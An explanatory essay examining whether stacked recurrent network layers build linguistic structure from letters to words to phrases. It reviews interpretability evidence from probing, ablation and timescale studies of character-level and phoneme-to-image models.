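# Do stacked recurrent layers build linguistic structure step by step? The claim and the interpretability evidence

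## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as the letters or words of a text, one element at a time. After each element, it updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, which carries information about earlier elements into the next step. A stacked recurrent network has several recurrent layers. The bottom layer receives the text, and each higher layer receives the hidden states of the layer below. Engineers used these networks for speech recognition, translation and text prediction during much of the 2010s, until transformers largely replaced them. Recent recurrent designs such as Mamba also stack many layers.

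These networks usually learn by predicting the next letter or word. The training program compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. The trained network produces text with real words and mostly correct grammar, even though nobody taught it grammar. A common explanation is that each layer detects regularities among the features of the layer below, where a feature is a property of the input that a unit or a direction in the layer's activations represents. On this account, successive layers build words from letters, phrases from words, and clauses from phrases.

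### The recurrent layer and the stack

In the simplest recurrent layer, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it, the hidden state at step *t* is

$$h_t = \varphi(U h_{t-1} + W x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is a vector that encodes the current letter or word, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the previous step, $U$ and $W$ are matrices of learned weights, and $\varphi$ is a nonlinear function such as tanh, which maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. Each number in $h_t$ is the activation of one unit. The weights are the same at every step. To predict the next word, the network multiplies $h_t$ by another matrix and converts the result into probabilities. Since $h_{t-1}$ depends on $h_{t-2}$, and so on back to the start, the equation sets no limit on how far back the relevant context can be.

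A stack repeats the equation with a layer number *l*, in the form that Pascanu, Gulcehre and colleagues (2013), in *How to Construct Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, give:

$$h_t^{(l)} = \varphi(U^{(l)} h_{t-1}^{(l)} + W^{(l)} h_t^{(l-1)}), \qquad h_t^{(0)} = x_t$$

The second layer thus has two inputs: the first layer's hidden state at the current step and its own hidden state from the previous step. It does not receive the letter itself or a signal that a word has ended. It receives one vector per character, so a 500-character text gives it 500 vectors. Any information the first layer does not preserve is lost to the layers above, unless the designer connects the input directly to every layer, as some do. Higher layers also do not feed back into lower ones, as Pascanu and colleagues point out.

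Every layer in an ordinary stack updates at every step, although people often suppose that the upper layers update less often, say once per word while the bottom layer updates at every letter. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the standard rule, in which a layer's state depends on its own state at the previous step and on the state of the layer below at the same step. No condition in the rule lets a layer skip an update. An upper layer can still change slowly, because suitable weights will keep its state nearly the same for many steps. Researchers have to measure whether a trained layer does this.

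Most of the recurrent networks that linguists and computer scientists have dissected use a more elaborate layer, the LSTM (long short-term memory). Jurafsky and Martin motivate it with the sentence "The flights the airline was canceling were full", where the plural "flights" has to influence the choice of "were" five words later, past the singular "airline". A simple recurrent layer tends to lose such information, partly because the training signal shrinks as it passes back through many steps. The LSTM adds a second vector, the memory cells $c_t$, and three gates:

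$$f_t = \sigma(U_f h_{t-1} + W_f x_t), \quad i_t = \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + W_i x_t), \quad o_t = \sigma(U_o h_{t-1} + W_o x_t)$$

$$g_t = \tanh(U_g h_{t-1} + W_g x_t), \quad c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \quad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ gives values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each cell's old content is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the proposed new content $g_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell appears in the hidden state. If a cell starts at 0.9 and no new content is added, after ten steps it holds 0.81 with a forget gate of 0.99, but less than 0.001 with a forget gate of 0.5.

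In a stacked LSTM, only the hidden state $h_t$ passes to the next layer. The memory cells stay within their own layer, so a value stored in a cell does not reach the layers above while the cell's output gate is closed. *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) gives the stacked equations with a layer number on every term, but one sentence in its text contradicts them by having the upper layer feed the lower one.

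### Where the idea comes from

Jurafsky and Martin compare a stack with the human visual system, whose early stages detect edges that later stages combine into regions and shapes. They suggest that the first layers of a stack can supply abstractions that a single layer would find hard to form, which seems to be one reason why stacks generally outperform single layers. The linguistic version appeared in 2013 in Hermans and Schrauwen's *Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, which described speech as phonemes, syllables, words, phrases, clauses and sentences on ever longer time scales, and proposed that stacked recurrent layers suit such a hierarchy. It is uncontroversial that language has these levels, but the idea that a trained network's layers line up with them is a hypothesis, and few people tested it for some years. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*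 (2017) noted that little research existed on how features combine across recurrent layers, and offered a different guess, that the initial layers hold abstract representations and the later layers hold task-specific ones.

*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990), the founding work on linguistic structure in recurrent networks, used a single recurrent layer. In one simulation, a program generated 200 sentences from a vocabulary of 15 words and joined them into a string of 4,963 letters without spaces. A network with 20 hidden units learned to predict the next letter. Its error was high at the first letter of each word and fell as the word went on, so its peaks roughly marked the word boundaries. The error indicated boundaries by degree, and Elman noted that a frequent two-word sequence could look like a single word.

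Another simulation used whole words as input, with a vocabulary of 29 words and 10,000 sentences two or three words long. Elman averaged the hidden states that each word produced and grouped the averages by similarity. Nouns separated from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and humans from other animals. A colleague warned him that averaging can create such groups artificially, so he also clustered all the individual occurrences, and none fell into another word's branch. He concluded that the hierarchy lay in the similarities among hidden states and that the architecture did not need to specify its depth or form in advance. His *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991) moved on to sentences with nested relative clauses, again using a simple recurrent network.

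Elman's 1990 hierarchy, however, is a classification of words, in which "boy" is a human noun and human nouns are animate nouns. The stacking claim is instead about parts and wholes, such as letters within words and words within phrases. Elman also used separate networks for letters and words, so neither went from letters to word classes by itself.

*Learning Complex, Extended Sequences Using the Principle of History Compression* (Schmidhuber, 1992) introduced a hierarchy of parts and wholes, based on the idea that a higher level needs only the inputs that the level below fails to predict, because predictable inputs carry no new information. The conference version, *Learning Unambiguous Reduced Sequence Descriptions*, gives the procedure. A bottom network learns to predict its next input. When it stops improving, the designer freezes its weights and adds a second network above it. When the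 bottom network fails to predict an input, the second network receives that input and a code for when it occurred. At all other steps, the second network does nothing. The designer can add further levels in the same way.

Elman's letter experiment suggests how this would work on text. His 4,963 letters made up 1,270 words, so if only the first letter of each word were surprising, a second level would receive about one letter in four, or one per word. Schmidhuber's own tests used artificial sequences. In one, the relevant events were 20 steps apart. Conventional training had not improved after more than a million sequences, whereas a two-network version of his system mostly needed fewer than 5,000. In that version, he also trained the lower network to predict the upper one's state, so that the lower network took over the upper one's work and, ideally, a single recurrent network was enough.

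In *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies* (1996), El Hihi and Bengio used delays and subsampling to give the upper levels of a network slower time scales. They assumed that long-range dependencies are insensitive to exact timing, so a coarse time scale is enough to capture them. They ran two tests, neither of which involved language. The first put the information about a sequence's class in its first three steps and followed it with noise, for total lengths of 10 to 100 steps. Networks with more time scales made fewer errors on this test. The second used data generated by a similar hierarchical network, which favours hierarchical learners.

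The belief that upper layers update rarely probably comes from these designs. In both, the designer chose to make the upper level slow. The ordinary stack has no such rule, so any division of labour between its layers has to be learned in training.

### A small example with numbers

Suppose the first layer's input encodes, for each word, whether it is a determiner such as "the", whether it is a verb, and whether it ends in -s. All units in this example are threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted input exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The first layer has two such units.

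- Unit D switches on at a determiner and stays on until a verb arrives. Its weights are 1 for the determiner input, 1 for its own previous value and −1 for the verb input, with a threshold of 0.5.
- Unit S is on whenever the current word ends in -s.

The second layer has one unit, P, with a weight of 1 from D, a weight of 1 from S and a threshold of 1.5. One active input gives a sum of 1, which is too little, and two give a sum of 2, so P fires only when D and S are on together. For the sentence "the keys open the door" the values run as follows:

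| | the | keys | open | the | door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D + S | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P in a second layer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P in the same layer as D and S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second layer, P marks "the keys" as a plural noun phrase, a property of the two words together that neither D nor S represents. This is a small example of what the stacking claim describes. P is a crude detector because it fires at "the bus" and misses "the children". Units in trained networks often match linguistic categories in the same approximate way.

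The last row of the table puts P into the same layer as D and S. Units in one recurrent layer receive each other's values from the previous step, so P now adds up the values that D and S had one word earlier. With the units in the order D, S, P, the recurrent weights are

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the bottom row holds the two weights that used to connect the layers. P still detects the plural noun phrase, one step late, at "open".

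The delay can matter when the task is to predict the verb. P in the second layer is ready at "keys", in time to favour "open" over "opens", while P in the single layer fires only once the verb has arrived. Training may find a way to avoid the delay. A unit that takes the previous value of D and receives the final -s directly from the input can fire at "keys", provided it also has a weight of −1 on the verb input so that "sings" in "the cook sings" does not activate it. Such shortcuts exist when one of the signals being combined is already in the input, but they do not exist for every function.

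### Depth and time

The three-unit result holds in general. Turek, Jain and colleagues proved in *Approximating Stacked and Bidirectional Recurrent Architectures with the Delayed Recurrent Neural Network* (2019) that any stack of *k* recurrent layers is exactly equivalent to a single recurrent layer whose output comes *k* − 1 steps later. The construction turns each layer into a block of units. The recurrent weights of the layers go on the diagonal of one large matrix, the weights between layers go just below the diagonal, and all other entries are zero. The states of layer *i* then reappear in block *i*, delayed by *i* − 1 steps. The proof extends to LSTMs.

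A network can therefore build structure through depth, by passing features up to the next layer, or through time, by passing them to the next step. Pascanu and colleagues made a related point when they called the depth of a recurrent network ambiguous. Even a single recurrent layer is deep when laid out in time, because an early input passes through the nonlinear function once per step before it affects a late output.

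Hermans and Schrauwen argued against treating extra time steps as a substitute for layers. Extra steps give old inputs more processing than new ones, and they saw no good reason why old inputs should need more. The most recent input may also need complex processing, but it passes through only one layer before the output. This is a fair objection to a single-layer network that must produce its output immediately. It is weaker when the output can come a step or two later, as it often can in language, since the verb that agrees with a subject may come several words after it.

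The theoretical benefit of stacking was long unclear. Goldberg (2015) said so in *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing*, while noting that a four-layer network had been crucial to good results in machine translation. Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026) answered part of the question in *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs*. They studied how many steps a linear recurrent network, which leaves out the function $\varphi$, can carry a number forward before reproducing it. With *L* layers of *n* units each, the limit is *L*(*n* − 1) steps, so adding a layer of the same width always increases capacity. For a fixed total number of units, a single wide layer has greater capacity but needs more weights. By their formulas, carrying one number forward 36 steps takes either four layers of 10 units, with 750 parameters, or one layer of 37 units, with 1,443.

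Stacking helps on the copying task even though the task contains no words or phrases and nothing in it is more abstract than anything else. Lizaire and colleagues also trained nonlinear recurrent networks on Shakespeare's text, letter by letter. The deeper networks did better at almost every parameter count, and the pattern resembled the one from the copying task. Better memory might therefore explain why stacks predict text well. Jurafsky and Martin's observation that stacks outperform single layers is compatible with the claim but gives it little support.

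Adding layers also cannot always replace nonlinear processing across time steps. Lizaire and colleagues proved that if a network applies its nonlinear function only between layers, and never between one step and the next, no fixed number of layers can track certain running states through sequences of arbitrary length. One example is whether the number of −1s so far is odd or even. On sequences of 20 steps, networks of this kind with four or eight layers came close to solving that task with more than 50 units per layer, while an ordinary recurrent network solved it with a single layer of fewer than 20 units.

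Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, lack the route through time because no hidden state passes from one step to the next within a layer. A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the text, the residual stream. Every layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which read from this vector and add their results to it. An attention head compares the current position with earlier ones and copies a weighted mixture of information from them to the current position. The MLP is a small network without recurrence that transforms each position's vector separately. If one computation needs the result of another, it has to come later in the order of the layers, at least until the model has written out a word and received it back as input. A transformer therefore has to build some structure through depth, while a stacked recurrent network can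 build it through depth or time.

### Three questions and the methods that answer them

The claim conflates three questions, and their answers can differ for the same network. The first is whether higher-level properties, such as membership of a noun phrase, are easier to read from later layers. The second is whether the later layers compute those properties from features of the earlier layers. The third is whether the network uses the properties to make its predictions.

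Probes test readability. A researcher freezes the trained network, runs it on text with known labels, records one layer's activations, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from them. Repeating this for every layer shows where the probe does best, but it reveals little about how a property arises. In the small example, a linear probe on the first layer would match P without error, because the probe can give D and S a weight of 1 each and set its own threshold at 1.5. The probe itself would then perform the second layer's computation. Equal scores in both layers would therefore not refute the claim, and a higher score in the second layer would not show whether that layer combined word-level features from below or built the property up in its own recurrent state.

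To learn whether a later layer computes a property from features in an earlier one, a researcher has to trace the connection. In a network of three units, reading the weights is enough. With hundreds of units per layer, the researcher has to intervene by changing one feature in the lower layer at one step, holding the upper layer's previous state fixed, and checking whether the upper feature changes as the claim predicts. For example, switching off D at "keys" lowers the sum from 2 to 1 and turns P off. Holding the previous state fixed ensures that the change doesn't reach the upper feature through the upper layer's own earlier state. Removing the whole lower layer would not be evidence for the claim, because everything above that layer depends on it in any stack, whatever the layers represent.

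The standard way to test whether a network uses a component is ablation. The researcher sets the component's activation to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measures what the network loses. The average is often safer, because the component may never be zero in normal operation, and the loss may then come from giving the next layer an unfamiliar input. If ablating P abolished the preference for "open" over "opens" after "the keys" and left other predictions intact, the network would be using P to choose the verb. If nothing changed, the network might not use P, even if a probe could read it well, or another unit might carry the same information. Hermans and Schrauwen, who set the output contribution of one layer at a time to zero, warned that one layer may push a prediction strongly down while another pushes it up, so removing either exaggerates its importance.

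Full support for the claim would require three findings about the same phrase-level property in the same network. First, the property would be easier to decode from an upper layer than from a lower one. Second, changing a word-level feature in a lower layer would change the property in the predicted way. Third, removing the property would disrupt the predictions that depend on the phrase.

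## A five-layer character model trained on Wikipedia

Hermans and Schrauwen tested their idea of a hierarchy of time scales on 1.4 billion characters of Wikipedia text, keeping the last 10 million as a test set. Their networks read one character at a time and predicted the next. All the layers were simple recurrent ones with the tanh function, not LSTMs.

The three trained networks had about 4.9 million parameters each, so that size would not explain a difference in results. One had a single layer and the other two had five. In one five-layer network, called the all-output network, every layer contributed directly to the prediction. In the other, the top-output network, only the fifth layer did.

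The top-output network needed a special training schedule because the error signal shrinks on its way down the stack and the lower layers learn little. Hermans and Schrauwen first trained a single layer. They then discarded its output weights, added a second layer on top, connected that layer to the output and trained the whole network again. They repeated this until the network had five layers, so each layer spent part of the training at the top.

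They scored the networks in bits per character, the average of $-\log_2 p$, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the character that came next. Lower scores are better.

| | Single-layer | All-output | Top-output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers × units per layer | 1 × 2,119 | 5 × 706 | 5 × 727 |
| Weight updates in training | 500,000 | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Bits per character | 1.610 | 1.557 | 1.541 |
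| Failures to close a parenthesis | 28% | 12% | 16% |

The five-layer networks predicted only slightly better than the single-layer network. The scores correspond to a geometric mean probability for the correct character of 32.8% in the single-layer network and 34.4% in the top-output network. The top-output network's small lead over the all-output network may come from its extra training. A larger all-output network, with 9.6 million parameters and a million updates, reached a score of 1.472, a bigger gain than stacking gave.

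### Silencing one layer's output

In the all-output network, Hermans and Schrauwen set one layer's contribution to the prediction to zero and left the rest of the network running. Removing the top layer's contribution worsened predictions the most, followed by the bottom layer's, while the three middle layers had less effect.

Hermans and Schrauwen also had the network continue the phrase "The meaning of life is". The intact network produced mostly real words and short stretches of correct grammar. When they removed the bottom layer's contribution, the text soon turned into long strings of capitals, digits and symbols. When they removed the top layer's contribution, the network produced word-length strings of common letters that contained plausible syllables, such as "elit toren on the marcel". They concluded that the top layer's contribution captures patterns longer than a word, and that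 the bottom layer's contribution is essential for the most basic statistics of the text.

Strange input alone does not explain the collapse. A generating network receives its own output as input, so one odd character could lead to more. But when the researchers gave the intact network a string of rare characters to continue, it consistently returned to normal text.

The test cuts only the direct path from a layer to the output. When this path is cut for the bottom layer, that layer still passes its hidden state to the second layer, so all the layers above still depend on it. The test therefore measures what a layer adds directly to the prediction, which may differ from what it represents or computes for the layers above. For this reason, the samples do not establish that the bottom layer handles letters and the top layer handles words. The middle layers could do much of the work of combining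 features and still seem unimportant. Hermans and Schrauwen suspected that these layers mainly prepare information for the top layer, but they did not test this by intervening on the connections between layers.

The offsetting contributions they warned about are also a problem. If the bottom layer's main direct effect is to lower the probability of rare characters, removing it would make those characters more probable even if other layers represent letters just as well.

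### How long a typo lasts in each layer

Hermans and Schrauwen measured timescales by running a network on two copies of the same text. After 100 characters, they introduced a typo into one copy by replacing a character with a random one. The copies were identical after that, so any remaining difference between the hidden states came from the typo. They recorded the distance between the two states in each layer, divided it by the distance at the moment of the typo, and averaged over 50,000 runs.

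In the all-output network, the effect faded quickly in the bottom three layers and lasted longer in the top two. In the top-output network, it faded fairly quickly in the bottom two layers and lasted very long in the top three, for about the same time in each. In the single-layer network, the effect dropped faster at first, but some of it remained for a long time.

A second test replaced the first 100 characters with text from elsewhere and then switched back to the original. Both five-layer networks took longer than the single-layer network to regain their normal accuracy, which suggests that they use a longer context to make predictions.

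Some difference between layers would appear even without learning. Suppose each layer is one linear unit that adds its input to 80% of its previous value at every step. Ten steps after a disturbance of size 1, the first layer retains $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$ of it. The disturbance in the second layer is $11 \times 0.8^{10} \approx 1.18$, because that layer has kept receiving the first layer's fading disturbance. The upper layer therefore has the longer memory, although both units follow the same rule.

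Hermans and Schrauwen therefore repeated the typo test on an untrained stack. They gave no figures, but reported that its layers differed far less than those of the trained networks. Training therefore produced most of the hierarchy of timescales, which is the strongest result in the paper.

However, the shape of that hierarchy depended on how they trained the network. They attributed the near-equal timescales in the top-output network to its training schedule, because the third and fourth layers had already acquired long memories when each was the top layer. If the levels of language determined what each layer does, two networks with the same number of layers and the same training text should have divided the work more similarly. Neither network had five distinct timescales matching letters, syllables, words, phrases and clauses.

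A unit can also have a long memory without representing anything abstract. One that stored the first letter of an article until the end would have an extremely long timescale but represent only a letter. The typo test measures how much of a difference survives in a layer, regardless of what that difference represents. Hermans and Schrauwen did not train probes for word classes or phrases, so their results leave open whether such properties are easier to read from the upper layers.

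### Closing parentheses

Hermans and Schrauwen came closest to finding a specific structural feature when they looked at parentheses. In one test passage, 296 characters separated an opening parenthesis from its closing partner. The top layer of the all-output network raised the score of the closing parenthesis throughout that stretch and lowered it immediately afterwards. The training sequences were only 250 characters long, so the network could not have memorised phrases this long. They proposed that the opening parenthesis puts the network into a nearly stable state that lasts until the closing one.

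They also gave each network 2,000 passages that ended in an opening parenthesis and let it continue the text. A run failed if the network produced no closing parenthesis within 500 characters or opened a second parenthesis first. The failure rates were 12% for the all-output network, 16% for the top-output network and 28% for the single-layer network. Stacking helped more with this task than with average prediction.

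Whether the text was inside a parenthesis was most visible in the top layer. This fits the stacking claim, because being inside a parenthesis is a property of a long stretch of text. But one character opens a parenthesis and another closes it, so a unit can track this property by switching on at the first and off at the second, without any features of words or phrases. Unit D in the small example worked in a similar way, switching on at a determiner and off at a verb.

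The network's mistakes also suggest that it tracks parentheses with a simple on-off state. When several sentences were inside one pair of parentheses, the network stopped predicting the closing parenthesis after the first full stop, although it handled the stops in abbreviations such as "e.g." correctly. It ignored an opening parenthesis at the start of a sentence. It also seemed unable to handle nested parentheses, perhaps because they are rare in the training text. Hierarchy matters most for nesting, because the network has to track how many parentheses are open, and an on-off state cannot represent that number. The generation test provides no evidence about nesting, because it counted any second opening parenthesis as a failure.

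### Single cells for quotes and line length

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, looked for similar features in individual LSTM memory cells. They trained networks of one to three layers to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* or in the Linux source code. One cell's value was high at the start of each line and fell with every character, in effect counting the length of the line. Another cell switched on inside quotation marks. Some cells responded to comments in the code or to the condition after an "if", and others responded more strongly as the indentation deepened.

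In one example, the quotation cell held its value for about 230 characters, although training passed the error signal back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that such cells first learn on short quotations and then generalise to longer ones.

These cells show that an LSTM can learn to track an interpretable long-range feature when trained only on prediction. They are weaker evidence about stacking, because Karpathy and colleagues did not report which layer each cell belonged to and did not ablate the cells. Most of the features also involve layout and punctuation, and none corresponds to a noun phrase or a clause.

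Karpathy and colleagues found that two layers generally predicted better than one, while a third gave mixed results. In every LSTM they examined, the gates in the first layer mostly took intermediate values, whereas the gates in higher layers were often almost fully open or closed. The researchers could not explain this difference. In the GRU, a gated recurrent layer simpler than the LSTM, the first layer seemed to make little use of its previous state. That would give the bottom layer a short memory, as in Hermans and Schrauwen's networks.

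### Does timescale rise with layer?

In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) measured timescales in LSTMs with a method from neuroscience. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* that had ", and" in the middle. The network read the second half of each sentence after either its real first half or an unrelated passage. Since the second half was the same in both cases, they could tell how long the earlier context lasted from how quickly the activations converged.

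Timescale rose with layer in four networks. In a word-level LSTM with two layers of 650 units, context lasted longer in the second layer than in the first. In a three-layer character LSTM, it lasted longest in the third. Chien and colleagues also found that context lasted longer in the second layer of a two-layer GRU and of a smaller two-layer LSTM.

Units in the same layer differ widely, which the layer's average does not show. In the top layer of the word-level LSTM, about 70% of the units had a timescale under three words, meaning that the difference between the two versions halved within three words. Only about 13% retained context for longer, with timescales over seven words. When a full stop instead of a comma separated the two parts, most units retained almost nothing from before it. Hermans and Schrauwen's network behaved similarly at a full stop inside parentheses. This reset suggests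 that the units respond to sentence boundaries as well as to the passage of time.

Chien and colleagues also ablated two small groups of longer-memory units in the top layer. Removing nine units with strong connections to the rest of the layer lowered the probability of the correct word more than removing nine random units did. Removing ten others lowered that probability less than random removal did overall, but slightly more at the last word of a sentence. The network evidently uses some of its longer-memory units, though the function of almost all of them is unknown.

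The order of the layers by length of memory can depend on the training data. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, trained the same three-layer LSTM design on two collections of text and measured how quickly the effect of a changed word faded from the memory cells. The second layer had a longer memory than the first when the model was trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, but a shorter one when it was trained on the Penn Treebank, a smaller collection of news text.

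Mahto and colleagues then built a version with timescales preset to three or four words in the first layer and a wide range in the second. It predicted slightly better than the ordinary network on both collections. When they silenced the second-layer units with the longest timescales (roughly 20 to 300 words), predictions of rare words worsened most. Rare words often depend on the topic of a passage, so these units may carry information about the topic rather than about phrases or clauses. This is another reason not to treat a long timescale as a sign of syntax.

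### Networks that learn where to put boundaries

If upper layers worked on words or phrases, a network would need to detect where each word or phrase ends. *A Clockwork RNN* (2014) avoids this problem by dividing a layer's units into groups that update at fixed intervals. The designer chooses the intervals, so they are not evidence that the network learned boundaries, and a fixed interval cannot match words of different lengths.

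*Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chung, Ahn and Bengio, 2016) describes a three-layer network that learns when to update each layer. Each layer except the top one has a detector that outputs 1 when a segment ends. The layer above receives new input only when this happens, and the layer that detected the boundary then resets its memory. In one passage of 270 characters, the first layer updated 270 times, the second 56 times and the third 9 times. The first layer's boundaries fell mostly at or just after spaces, and sometimes inside words, as between "tele" and "phone". The second layer's boundaries were harder to interpret, and one of them split the phrase "a little closer" after "a".

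Kádár, Chrupała and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Hierarchical Multiscale LSTM*, reran the model with code from its creators and could not reproduce these segments. They came close to the published prediction scores on the Penn Treebank, but those scores depended little on the boundaries. Changing one setting of the boundary detector lowered the ratio of first-layer to second-layer boundaries from 4.67 to 1.48 but left the score at 1.27 bits per character. An ordinary three-layer LSTM with a simpler output stage scored 1.26. The network evidently did not need to find words and phrases to predict well, even though its architecture was designed to find them.

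Ordinary LSTMs can also learn word boundaries without a detector. In *Tabula nearly rasa*, Hahn and Baroni (2019) trained character models on Wikipedia text with all the spaces removed. In one of these models, the three-layer network that Chien and colleagues later measured, the activation of a single unit tended to rise at the ends of words. A threshold on that unit alone identified word endings with an F1 score of 87.7 out of 100 (F1 penalises both missed and false boundaries), and a probe on the full hidden state scored 93.0. The unit also responded to parts of words, such as "co" in "co-produced", and the German and Italian models had similar units. These units mark boundaries by degree, as Elman's error peaks do.

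A recent design has produced clearer groups above the word. In *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) trained a network, H-Net, on raw bytes. Recurrent Mamba-2 layers read the text, and a transformer processes the chunks. The training objective sets a target for the average chunk length, but the network learns where to place the boundaries. With one stage of chunking, it placed most boundaries at spaces. With two stages, prediction improved, and the second stage sometimes joined words, as in "the backbone" and "such as". "The backbone" is a noun phrase, but "such as" is only a common word pair, so the chunks do not consistently match the constituents of a parse tree.

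## A stacked network that maps phoneme sequences to images

Predicting the next character rewards a network for tracking spelling and punctuation, which may be why the long-range features in character models mostly tracked quotation marks, parentheses and line lengths. In *From phonemes to images*, Gelderloos and Chrupała (2016) gave a stacked network a task that depends on meaning. The network receives a photograph's caption as a string of phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish words, and has to predict what the photograph shows. The string has no spaces or other marks between words.

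### The network and its training

The captions came from MS-COCO, which contains more than 163,000 photographs with at least five captions each. A speech synthesis program converted the captions to phonemes. Gelderloos and Chrupała then removed the markers for stress, pauses and word boundaries, but kept a record of the boundaries for later tests.

The network has three recurrent layers of 1,024 units. Each is a GRU, which has no separate memory cells and instead blends its previous state with a newly computed candidate $\tilde h_t$:

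$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1}), \qquad r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})$$

$$\tilde h_t = \varphi(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1})), \qquad h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

The update gate $z_t$ sets how much of the candidate replaces the old state. A unit whose update gate stays at 0 keeps its value no matter how many phonemes the network reads. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state enters the candidate. Each layer also adds its input to its output, which speeds up training and lets information from lower layers reach the top layer even if the layers in between do nothing with it.

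After the last phoneme, the network multiplies the top layer's final state by a matrix to get a predicted image vector $\hat{\imath}$. The target vector $i$ comes from a separate, already trained image-recognition network, and consists of that network's activations just before its final output. Training reduces the cosine distance between the two vectors:

$$L = 1 - \frac{\hat{\imath} \cdot i}{\lVert \hat{\imath} \rVert \, \lVert i \rVert}$$

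The distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction. The error signal enters the stack only through the top layer's state at the last step.

To check what the network had learned, Gelderloos and Chrupała used each test caption to rank 5,000 images. The correct image was among the first five for 18.0% of captions, against 0.1% by chance. They also trained two networks on whole words. The phoneme network did better than the one that added up word vectors and ignored word order (15.8%), but worse than the other, a GRU (20.5%).

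The network worked best with three layers when its input was phonemes and with one layer when its input was words. This is modest evidence for the stacking claim, since the extra layers helped only when the network had to get from phonemes to words by itself. However, a caption is much longer in phonemes than in words, so the extra layers may have helped by improving memory. Lizaire and colleagues showed that they can do this even when there is nothing to abstract.

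### From form to meaning

Gelderloos and Chrupała compared the three layers of their best phoneme network in several ways.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a word-boundary probe | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Share of real boundaries the probe found | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with human ratings of similar meaning | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| The same, for frequent words only | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
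| Correlation with difference in sound | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| Average position of shared phonemes, counted from the end | 12.1 | 14.9 | 16.8 |

The boundary probe predicted, at each phoneme, whether a word ended there. Since 29% of phonemes end a word, a probe that always predicted "no" would score 0.71. Gelderloos and Chrupała also trained probes directly on the phonemes, which scored 0.80 with single phonemes, 0.87 with pairs added, and 0.95 with sequences of up to four. The bottom layer was therefore about as informative as two phonemes, and the top layer was only slightly more informative than one.

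Word boundaries became less clear in the upper layers, although one might expect them to become clearer if those layers assembled phonemes into words. The upper layers could still represent words, because a layer can represent "bench" without marking where the word ends. Boundaries are also less useful for predicting an image than for predicting text, where the first letter of a new word is hard to guess. That may be why Hahn and Baroni found a unit for word endings in a character model.

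To compare meanings, Gelderloos and Chrupała used 3,000 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. They fed each word to the network on its own and measured how similar the final states of the two words in each pair were in each layer. The correlations in the table compare rankings, so 1 would mean that the layer and the human raters ordered the pairs identically. The correlation tripled from the bottom layer to the top, but the word-level GRU's correlations were higher still, at 0.48 for all words and 0.60 for frequent ones.

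They measured how different two words sound by edit distance, the number of phonemes one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other, divided by the length of the longer word. "Cat" and "cap" are 1/3 apart, and "cat" and "dog" are 1 apart. A negative correlation means that similar-sounding words produce similar states. Sound mattered more than meaning in layer 1 and less in layer 3. The top layer still kept some information about sound, since its correlation with edit distance was −0.15, compared with only −0.08 for the human ratings.

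For the whole-caption analysis in the last row of the table, Gelderloos and Chrupała matched each caption with the one whose final state was most similar in each layer, then located the phoneme strings they shared. In layer 1, the nearest neighbour of "A metallic bench on a path in the park" was "A man riding a bicycle on a path in a park", which ends with nearly the same sounds but describes a different scene. In layer 3, it was "A stone park bench sitting in an empty green park", which shares the main object. On average, the shared strings were further from the end of the caption in higher layers. Gelderloos and Chrupała concluded that higher layers retain information for longer, much as Hermans and Schrauwen had found in their character model.

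The task could produce much of this difference. The network predicts the image from only the top layer's final state, so that layer has to retain information from the start of the caption, whereas a lower layer can discard a phoneme once the layer above has used it. Captions also tend to name the main object first. *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2016) reports that a word-level network that predicted images gave extra weight to words at the start of the sentence. A top layer that groups captions by their main object will therefore match them on early phonemes even if it discards everything else, so the measure cannot separate how long a layer retains information from which information it retains.

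The layer figures also come from a single trained network, even though training varied noticeably with the random starting weights. Gelderloos and Chrupała did not compare that network with an untrained stack.

### Spoken captions

In *Representations of language in a model of visually grounded speech signal*, Chrupała, Gelderloos and Alishahi (2017) then replaced phonemes with synthetic speech made from the MS-COCO captions and trained a network with five recurrent layers on it. A convolutional layer first shortens the audio sequence. An attention layer above the recurrent stack takes a weighted average of the top layer's states over the whole utterance, and training brings this average closer to the matching image than to other images. As before, a network that received written words needed only one recurrent layer.

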